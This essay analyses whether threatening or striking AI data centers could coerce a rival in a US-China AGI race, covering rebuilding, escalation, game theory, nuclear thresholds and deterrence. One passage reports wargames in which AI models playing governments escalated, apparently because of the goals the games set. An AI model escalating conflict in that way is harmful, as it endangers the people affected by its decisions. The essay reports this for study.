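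The American raid on Iran in June 2025 involved 125 aircraft for three sites. Those sites were much better protected than a data center, so the ratio does not apply to data centers. But Israel had already been attacking Iran for more than a week before the raid. Neither China nor the United States would be nearly as open to attack at the start of a war, and attacking either country's air defenses first would make a limited raid look much more like a general offensive.

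### Rebuilding

An attack would delay an AI program by less than the share of chips it destroyed might suggest. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute this year, some 2% of the country's GDP. The one-gigawatt first phase of Stargate UAE is to cost $30 billion. A year of the companies' spending would pay for about 22 such projects, so losing one would equal a little over two weeks of investment. The physical delay would be longer, because money cannot immediately replace chips, transformers or a grid connection.

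Suppose a country's installed compute doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If the attack spares the factories and construction sites, the country adds as much compute over the next year as it had before the attack, and it returns to its old total after about 11 months. A model that needed exactly that much compute would be delayed by about 11 months, but one that needed twice as much would be delayed by only about six, because the destroyed chips would have been a smaller share of the total by then.

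The government could shorten the delay by requisitioning the chips that survived. If the leading project had been using a tenth of the country's compute before the attack, the surviving tenth could in principle replace all the compute the project had been using. In practice those chips would be scattered among many owners, and some would be poorly suited to training. Algorithms would also keep improving, so later models would need less compute than the ones the attack interrupted.

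To prevent a recovery, an attacker would have to destroy new data centers as they opened or attack the factories that make the chips. Repeated strikes on data centers would turn a raid into a war lasting months. If each week of fighting carried a 1% risk of disaster, Schelling's illustrative figure, the risk over six months would be about 23%. Attacking the factories would widen the war, because many of the most advanced chips, including those that American AI companies depend on, come from Taiwan. It would also have little effect on a project that was nearly finished and already had the chips it needed.

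Even so, a temporary delay might be enough for some purposes. An attacker that was six months behind could use an 11-month delay to overtake its rival, provided the rival did not retaliate against the attacker's data centers. It could also use the time to negotiate. But a victim that expected to recover within a year would have less reason to make a lasting concession, and the strike would give it a good reason to build its next generation of data centers in secret.

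### When there is little time to decide

A slow project can still produce a fast crisis if the rival finds out late. Suppose a project takes nine months. Foreign spies notice it after six, and analysts need two more to be confident of what it is. The rival's leaders then have one month to warn, negotiate and decide whether to attack. If AI systems do enough of the research to finish the project in three months, and the spies and analysts are no faster, the project will be finished before anyone abroad notices it.

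This would recreate the short deadline of the Cuban missile crisis without the photographs that showed Kennedy what he was facing. CNAS warns that its four phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders can't observe it, so leaders might not know whether they were early, late or mistaken. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, examines whether the greatest danger is this ambiguous period before AGI or the speed of the race. The two dangers could easily combine, since a fast race would leave less time to resolve ambiguous evidence.

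A short deadline makes a threat more frightening, because either side could blunder, but it also leaves the target little time to comply. The target might halt a training run in a few minutes, but proving to a suspicious rival that it has stopped could take much longer than the rival will wait. And if the project is about to succeed, the target may prefer to finish it and negotiate from strength.

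Having to act quickly also rules out most of the milder options. A government that had months could start with covert sabotage and watch the results. With only a few days, it would have to start with whatever was most likely to work, probably a large open attack. The gradual confrontation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagined depends on early detection as much as on self-restraint.

### Small raids and large campaigns

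A small attack carries little escalation risk and does little to stop the project, while a large one might stop it but could be so dangerous that the target would not believe the threat.

The worked example can show this if the escalation risk grows with the number of sites hit. Suppose each site hit adds an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the other starting values stay the same.

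| Attack | Chance it stops the project (s) | Escalation risk | Target gives up if the risk is above | Attacker will strike if the risk is below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | 0.1 | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0% | The attack is not worth its cost |
| 40 sites out of 200 | 0.2 | 3.9% | 8% | 1% | The target carries on, and the attacker holds back |
| All 60 sites of a concentrated program | 0.9 | 5.8% | 4.5% | 8% | The threat works |
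| All 200 sites of a dispersed program | 0.9 | 18% | 4.5% | 8% | The attacker would not go through with it |

If destroying every site gives a 90% chance of stopping the project, the threat works against a program with 47 to 83 sites. With more than 83, the campaign is too dangerous for the attacker. With fewer than 47, the risk of war is too small to make up for the target's doubt that the attack will come. If the target were certain of being attacked, it would give up even then, because it would expect to lose the project.

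The exact numbers are not meaningful, but the pattern seems robust. The attacker's chance of success and the risk of war both depend on the size of the attack, although the original example treated them as separate. An attacker therefore cannot simply choose a risk within the range where threats work. Whether any attack falls within that range depends largely on how concentrated the target's program is. Coercion might be possible against a program with a few dozen megacampuses, but probably not against one spread across hundreds of smaller sites.

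Duration matters in the same way. If the risk is 1% a week, an attacker that will accept at most 8% would reach its limit after about eight weeks. In the rebuilding example, the victim took 11 months to return to its old total, so this attacker would have to stop long before the victim could restore its program.

The assumption that every site adds the same risk is probably wrong. Stokes's remark about crossing a threshold suggests that the first bomb on the other country's soil could create much of the danger, with the fiftieth adding comparatively little. A single small raid would then carry most of the risk for a tenth of the effect, so an attacker that had decided to strike at all would have a reason to strike widely. The target would have to assume that the first explosions were the start of something larger. A small attack would therefore be more frightening than the table implies,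 but a government would also be less likely to order one.

Cyberattacks are the obvious way to try to escape the dilemma, because one operation might reach many sites without bombing. An attacker who could reliably stop a program this way would not need escalation risk, but without that reliability, the low risk of escalation would be a weakness. Stokes's report has a passage about cyberattacks not provoking large-scale retaliation. This is reassuring to a planner who wants to do damage, but by Schelling's reasoning it means that the target has little to fear beyond the damage itself.

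### What exercises and models add

No such attack has happened, so some researchers have turned to games. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes Two Moonshots, an exercise RAND ran six times, in which players had two turns to respond to a Chinese crash program to build AGI. The tabletop exercises that MIRI cites involved more sabotage, which slowed the rival projects but did not stop them.

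An exercise of this kind can reveal options that officials had overlooked, or disagreements about who has the authority to act. It can't measure escalation risk, partly because the players know that nobody will die. With only six runs, an outcome that never occurred could still have a true frequency as high as 39% among similar players, at the 95% confidence level. Two turns allow only a first decision and one reaction, whereas much of the danger in the Cuban missile crisis came from forces that stayed on alert and in contact for days.

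Schelling's mechanism is also hard to test with a tabletop exercise, because accidents and unauthorized acts happen only if the organizers include them. If half the crises in a game get out of control, that may mostly reflect the odds the organizers chose.

Results can also depend on what the players have been told to achieve. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports wargames in which AI models played governments. Unlike in earlier experiments by a researcher named Payne, the models had no specified goals and could make any move instead of choosing from a menu. The article suggests that AI models escalate because of the objectives a game sets, not because of their own disposition. But it covers three cases with only a few runs each and, by its own account, cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The same caution applies to human players, who will probably try sabotage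 more often if told that they must prevent a Chinese AGI than if told to protect the country.

Mathematical models, by contrast, have explicit assumptions but leave out most of what makes a crisis unpredictable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth in the model, yet both countries end up sabotaging each other.

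A simple example (the numbers are not Root's) shows why. Each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and the victim gets 1. Sabotage therefore gains a country one point whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival sabotages it.

Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the rivalry worse: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a preemptive strike. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate by letting them punish cheating in the next round. It may not do so here because a breakthrough could make one side impossible to punish.

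Sabotage is common in the model because it benefits the saboteur, but it does not make the victim stop, so this result does not support coercion. Adding a shared risk of war to the simple example would not change that. If each act of sabotage also carried a chance of a disaster in which both countries lost 100 points, sabotage would stop being worthwhile once that chance passed 1%, because the expected loss would exceed the one-point gain. The risk would deter the saboteur and leave the AI projects running. Schelling's threat works only if the risk weighs more heavily on the country with the project than on the country making the threat, and in a symmetrical game it weighs equally on both.

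The last version of Root's model includes dangers that build up as AI advances, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and the spread of the technology to others. These dangers could make cooperation possible. A separate RAND report on whether to accelerate AGI also weighs the advantage of being first against such dangers, including great-power conflict. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each state.

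Whether a model's result favors sabotage or restraint depends mainly on the payoffs its designer assumes, and nobody knows the true payoffs. Still, a government that fears its own AI could be much easier to coerce. If the target in the worked example comes to value its project at 20 instead of 50, because it has begun to doubt that it could control the result, it gives up once the escalation risk passes 1.4% instead of 5%. But an open attack could also have the opposite effect, by convincing the government that its rival was the more urgent danger.

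### Making an attack pointless

Two proposals from RAND researchers would have the United States abandon threats of this kind and focus on being able to survive an attack. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterward, so that leaders don't have to launch on a warning that may be false. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AI in a strategy they call AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter any new military capabilities a rival's AI produced. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

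The second part of the strategy, defending against AI-enabled weapons, may be the more important. Resilience makes an attack on American AI less likely to succeed, but it doesn't reduce an American president's own temptation to attack China. Good defenses would, because falling behind would no longer look like the end of American independence. Suppose such defenses halved both the value of a project to its owner and the attacker's gain from stopping it, while resilience in the target country cut the chance of a successful attack from 0.8 to 0.4. The target would then give up only if the escalation risk was above 3%, and the attacker would strike only if it was below 1%. No level of risk meets both conditions, so no threat would work, and an attack would rarely be worth making.

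Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has more diplomacy in it. It has four parts:

- Each country would formally promise not to attack the other's AI development, and they would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States would put much more effort into watching AI progress abroad, which Mazarr thinks will become more important than watching foreign militaries.
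- It would keep investing in AI so as never to fall decisively behind.
- It would protect its AI infrastructure by hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating it, and prepare society more broadly for AI-related emergencies.

Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for the promises to be enough by themselves. They would be even harder to believe if American agencies were also following Stokes's advice and working out what intelligence would justify a strike. Governments do plan for wars they hope to avoid, so the planning would not strictly contradict the promises, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to ignore it.

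Mazarr's proposal also depends on his expectation that superintelligence will come gradually. If one country could gain a decisive lead within weeks, resilience would protect the project its rival most feared, and the rival could stop it only with a very large attack. Frelinger and Mueller rely less on gradual progress because they want to prepare for whatever happens, but it is hard to prepare defenses against weapons that no one has invented yet.

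Either strategy would take years. The UAE's review of a single project, the Stargate campus, began soon after the first Iranian attacks and was still unfinished six months later. During those years, a rival could see its chance to attack disappearing and decide to strike. The danger would be greatest if the defender was close to a breakthrough while its program was still concentrated in a few dozen places. Spreading out early, before anyone thinks a decisive lead is near, would give a rival much less reason to hurry.

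Dispersal also makes training harder, because chips at separate sites are harder to coordinate. Companies have good reasons for building large campuses and would not give them up just to prevent a crisis between two governments unless somebody paid them to. If only one country dispersed, it would also gain an advantage over the other. If the American program were resilient and the Chinese one fragile, for example, Washington would have less to fear from Beijing and more freedom to threaten it. Chinese leaders would then need either a resilient program of their own or a promise they could believe.

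## A strike between the United States and China: nuclear thresholds

The calculations above assumed that each site an attacker hit would add a small chance of nuclear war. This could happen in several ways. A government might mistake the attacking missiles or bombers for nuclear ones, or lose radars and networks that its nuclear forces also need. Its declared policy might treat the loss of data centers as grounds for nuclear use. Or it might be so afraid of being disarmed by a rival's AI that it would take almost any risk.

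Talmadge (2021), in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*, judged that the risk of Chinese nuclear use was very low but growing. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, was more worried about a regional war escalating than about a "mass attack" on the United States.

### Missiles and bombers that look nuclear

Several weapons that could destroy a data center can also deliver a nuclear strike, including the American B-2 bomber and many cruise missiles. A radar operator who detects one coming can't tell whether it is carrying a nuclear weapon.

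Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, doubt that such a mistake would lead to a nuclear launch. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour covers the last 100 kilometers in six minutes. In that time the target would have to confirm the warning, reach its leaders, get a decision and carry out the order. If it waited, it would soon learn whether the bombs were nuclear. Stealth aircraft might give no warning. The argument is weaker for aircraft that the target detects from 1,000 kilometers away, because it would then have an hour to launch, although its leaders could also use that time to think.

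Ballistic missiles give a clearer warning, and China has become better at detecting them. Kroenig and Massa wrote in 2021 that China lacked a robust early-warning system, but the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, summarized in Erickson (2025), describes satellites that can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch. An alert can reach a command center within three or four minutes. China has also probably loaded more than 100 missiles into silos. The Pentagon believes that China is moving toward an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch before the incoming warheads landed. Under that posture, China could start a nuclear war by responding to a false alarm. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so Chinese leaders would have perhaps 25 minutes to decide whether to launch.

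A conventional raid probably wouldn't set off China's early-warning system. Its satellites look for the hot exhaust of large rockets, which cruise missiles and stealth bombers don't produce. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, China probably wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft for air defense, not to trigger a nuclear launch. The paper gives more cause for concern about false alarms. One safeguard against them is to require two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack independently, but Chinese interest in merging sensor data, and optimism that AI can recognize a false alarm, could weaken that safeguard.

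New long-range hypersonic gliders, which ride into the upper atmosphere on rockets, could make a conventional attack easier to mistake for a nuclear one. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, expects early-warning satellites to become the best way to detect these gliders, so a conventional glider would show up on a system built to warn of nuclear attack. China would need such weapons more than the United States would, because most of its conventional missiles cannot reach Virginia or Texas. A Chinese missile attack on American data centers might therefore be easier to mistake for a nuclear attack than an American raid on Chinese ones. But a president who saw a handful of missiles approaching could wait to respond, because American submarines would survive whatever the missiles carried.

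### Air defenses, radars and command links

An attacker may have to destroy defenses to reach a data center, and some of those defenses may also protect nuclear forces. Acton calls strikes on radars, satellites or communication links "incidental attacks" when they are meant to win a conventional fight but also weaken the other side's control over its nuclear weapons.

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) describes two more ways this could lead to nuclear use. In "misinterpreted warning", a state that loses early-warning sensors to conventional weapons concludes that its enemy is preparing a nuclear strike. In the "damage-limitation window", a state fears it will soon be unable to reduce the harm from a nuclear war, for example by shooting down incoming missiles, and feels pressure to act while it still can.

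Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, describes what an American air and naval campaign would endanger in China. The nuclear and conventional versions of the DF-21 missile belong to separate brigades attached to the same bases. Crews can reportedly switch the newer DF-26 between nuclear and conventional warheads. China uses the same coastal transmitters to communicate with its attack submarines and with those that carry nuclear missiles. Destroying radars and air defenses would also open corridors for American aircraft to reach nuclear forces later. China might tolerate any one of these losses, since it has long-range missiles far to the west, but together they could look like an attempt to disarm it. Talmadge argued that Chinese leaders might then see limited nuclear use as their "least-bad response".

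Talmadge was writing about a major war, probably over Taiwan. An attacker interested only in AI would have no reason to hit missile bases or submarine transmitters, so the main overlap between the two campaigns is in air defense. China has encouraged companies to build data centers in its interior, where power is cheap. The overlap could be serious in Inner Mongolia, which has both a national computing hub and one of the new missile silo fields. The hub and the silos are a few hundred kilometers apart, but an attacker might have to disable radars that help to protect both.

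Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders initially think one American air raid in a thousand would be the opening of a nuclear attack. They then learn that this raid has destroyed radars near their missiles, which they consider ten times as likely in a nuclear attack as in a conventional one. Their estimate rises to about 1%. If they consider the damage a hundred times as likely, it rises to about 9%. They might still not launch. If such a suspicion led to nuclear use one time in ten, the overall risk would be 0.1% in the first case and 0.9% in the second. Both are far below the 5% at which the target gives up in the worked example.

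Kroenig and Massa would probably consider even one time in ten too high an estimate. They argue that "use it or lose it" is a false choice, because a government that fears for its nuclear weapons can negotiate, retaliate with conventional forces, send its submarines to sea or hide its mobile missiles in tunnels. Firing the weapons at a country with a secure second-strike force would bring on the attack it was trying to avoid. In brief studies of the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, they found no nuclear escalation of this kind. Ukraine's later attacks on Russian radars and bombers did not lead to it either. They add that entanglement can even be stabilizing, because a disarming strike would have to destroy every launcher that might be nuclear.

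This argument is persuasive about deliberate launches. But Kroenig and Massa accept that a threatened state might put its forces on alert or let junior commanders launch, and that either step could plausibly lead to an accident. Schelling's mechanism requires only that risk. If submarines hurried to sea and missile crews left their bases during an air campaign, some of the conditions of October 1962 would return even if nobody in Beijing wanted to use a nuclear weapon. Talmadge, however, judges that China's tight central control makes an unauthorized launch very unlikely.

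China might also fail to notice the danger. In *Dangerous Confidence?*, Cunningham and Fravel (2019) found that Chinese experts were confident that a war with the United States would not become nuclear. Their American counterparts worried more about accidental escalation, but were more confident that any nuclear use could stay limited. Each side could therefore take a risk that the other thought reckless. An American attack meant to coerce China could create a real danger of escalation without putting much pressure on Beijing.

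### Military work in commercial data centers

Data centers can be entangled too, if they run military systems. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that civilian and military uses of AI are almost impossible to tell apart. The same software can plan deliveries or coordinate a swarm of drones. To tell which use a data center serves, an inspector would need to see code and data that neither government would want to reveal.

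In November 2024, Anthropic announced that it had put its Claude model in a Top Secret environment so that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, could evaluate risks. This was a safety evaluation and had nothing to do with launching weapons. A foreign intelligence service that knew only that a nuclear agency was using Claude might suspect that the model had a role in launching them.

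Commercial data centers are unlikely to carry launch orders. Nuclear weapon systems operate largely apart from outside networks, as the political scientist James Fearon notes in the same collection. A government that lost a commercial site might lose intelligence analysis, logistics or help with conventional targeting, but it could probably still order a nuclear strike.

The government that owned the lost systems would not know how much the attacker had known about their use. If the site had helped to process missile warnings, the government would have to decide whether the attacker had disrupted those warnings by accident or on purpose. This uncertainty could be more dangerous than the loss itself, especially if radars had stopped working on the same night.

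Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, such as running it on separate hardware. Their main aim is to make restraint easier to verify. The distinction would also make an attack on a civilian data center easier to recognize as limited, and therefore less frightening.

### What American and Chinese policies cover

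The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* reserves them for "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". These include attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems.

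This remains American policy. In March 2026 Colby told senators that he did not expect to conduct another formal review and called the policy from President Trump's first term "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*). In August he and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, again said the policy would not change (Arms Control Association, 2026).

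The policy could cover data centers because they are infrastructure, but it is much less clear whether an attack on one would be "significant" or "strategic", and the review deliberately leaves some ambiguity. A raid that wrecked one campus and killed few people seems unlikely to qualify, while a campaign that crippled the whole American AI industry might. The wording also covers the infrastructure of American partners such as Bahrain and the UAE, but the United States gave no sign of considering a nuclear response when Iran attacked data centers there.

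Acton thought the 2018 threat to answer attacks on command and warning systems with nuclear weapons was disproportionate, and that rivals might dismiss it as bluster. That objection is stronger for a nuclear threat meant to protect a commercial data center. The Pentagon is trying to make smaller nuclear threats more believable. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, reports that a review due to produce new guidance will recommend more limited nuclear options, which probably means more short-range, lower-yield weapons. Correll presented these as a way to deter adversaries from using their own. They would also let a president threaten something less than all-out war after a devastating attack on AI infrastructure, though China could retaliate in kind.

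A government could go further and plan to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war it was losing, a posture the political scientist Vipin Narang calls asymmetric escalation. *Threading the Needle* notes that potential targets can adopt such postures to make limited conventional attacks riskier. Talmadge points out that the states that have relied on such threats mostly feared losing important territory to an invading army. For China, only a war over Taiwan comes close to that situation. To protect data centers with such a threat, either country would have to persuade its rival that it valued them as highly as territory.

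China's official policy is simpler. In its 2019 defense white paper, China promises "no first use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reprints this text and a November 2025 paper that reaffirms the pledge and promises improvements in "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". China has also proposed that the five officially recognized nuclear powers make the same promise to one another, as Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes.

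Foreign analysts have long argued over whether China's no-first-use pledge has unstated exceptions. China's 2013 white paper did not mention the pledge, and Acton (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2013) doubted colleagues who saw nothing new in the omission. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that official documents now repeat the pledge consistently. The most important disputed case is a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*, a comment on an earlier white paper, found no exception for such an attack in the text. Talmadge argues that leaders who feared losing their nuclear weapons might break the pledge, whatever its wording.

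An ordinary data center falls outside even this disputed exception. If China kept its word, it would have to answer an American attack with non-nuclear weapons. Cunningham and Fravel describe cyberattacks, attacks on satellites and conventional missiles as its alternative sources of leverage. Chinese nuclear doctrine would therefore add little to the coercive force of an American attack. If China attacked, it would face a more open-ended American nuclear threat, though the president could choose not to carry it out.

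### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Fear of being disarmed could change this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that a rival's superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence. A government that shared this belief would have to decide what to do while it still had its weapons.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the consequences of the race to AGI depend on whether the belief is true. If nuclear deterrence survives, the first country to build AGI will not rule the world. It might win proxy wars far from its rivals' territory, but it could not safely invade its rivals. If deterrence fails, every country is in danger, whoever wins the race. Goldstein and Salib are unsure about a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, that superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions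 of tiny drones. Nuclear weapons use old technology and are not connected to networks that a hacker could reach, and physics limits how far anyone can detect a submarine through churning seawater. The systems that transmit launch orders might be easier targets.

Fearon is more confident that deterrence would survive. To escape deterrence, a country would need either a nearly perfect defense or a first strike that destroyed virtually all of its rival's weapons. That strike would have to find submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. The target could make this harder by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random and sending codes on paper.

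Arithmetic supports Fearon. If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. If the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one survives. These figures assume that the failures are independent, but a cyberattack that worked against one launcher might work against all of them, which would make complete success much more likely. Fearon answers that a cyberattack would probably disable a command network only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

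Missile defense has similar problems. A country that could no longer rely on ordinary missiles could use ones that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, or small bombs smuggled into its rival's territory beforehand. Fearon admits that a sufficiently godlike AI could overcome any of these, but thinks that assuming unlimited powers means giving up on useful analysis. He would rather start from what no computer could do, such as predict a coin toss that a general makes in private.

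Fearon has the better case on this question, at least for large arsenals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang need only a possibility of disarmament to explain why a government would be frightened, but a project's owner would have to be nearly certain of disarming its rival before it dared to attack. Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. Countermeasures take years, and he accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's forces more promising until the target adapts. He expects the greater danger to come from an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

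The countermeasures could be dangerous too, because they would raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might give more people the authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. A weaker state might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in place, hoping that the effect on the climate would deter everyone. These measures would also break sharply with current practice in China, whose 2025 white paper emphasizes highly centralized command. The Jamestown Foundation thinks automated retaliation is unlikely there.

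### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller of RAND, a co-author of the AGI Rideout strategy, argues in the Perry World House collection that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than its capabilities. A leader who expects a disarming strike might attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Mueller compares a Chinese government facing decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because it thought the alternative was worse.

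Leaders do not have to think this way. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies build AGI first and then copy it, in which case bombing those companies would be counterproductive. According to Liang, Colby said in August 2026 that neither country can "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons. That is close to Fearon's view and hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. An official who agreed with Colby would see less reason to bomb a Chinese data center. Mueller advises the country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily, but concedes that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it because they need investors.

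Such beliefs affect the threat in the worked example. Suppose that anyone who expects the project to disarm the rival values it at ten times the usual amount. The owner's value rises from 50 to 500, and the rival's gain from stopping the project rises from 100 to 1,000, equal to its loss in a nuclear disaster.

| Who thinks the project would disarm the rival? | Owner gives up if the risk is above | Rival will strike if the risk is below | Does any level of risk work? |
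|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 7% | Yes, 5% to 7% |
| Only the rival | 5% | 79% | Yes, 5% to 79% |
| Only the owner | 59% | 7% | No |
| Both | 59% | 79% | Only 59% to 79% |

Coercion is easiest when the rival is terrified of the project and the owner doesn't see why, because the owner then has little reason to keep it. The owner must still understand how frightened the rival is. But a government is unlikely to stay indifferent to a weapon that its enemy would risk nuclear war to prevent, and the rival's alarm may even convince the owner that the project is worth more than it had thought. If both come to believe that the project could disarm the rival, the threat works only when catastrophe is more likely than not.

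These figures keep the chance of an attack at 50%, but a terrified rival would be more likely to attack. If the owner were certain of an attack, it would give up once the risk of nuclear disaster passed 9%, compared with zero under the original values. The belief in disarmament still makes the project harder to abandon, and a small raid on commercial buildings seems likely to produce a risk much lower than 9%.

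A government that feared for its deterrent could also put its nuclear forces on alert instead of bombing, and promise to stand them down if the project stopped. But the project's owner might doubt that promise. The government could not be sure that the work had not resumed elsewhere, so it might keep its forces on alert long after the chips were shut off.
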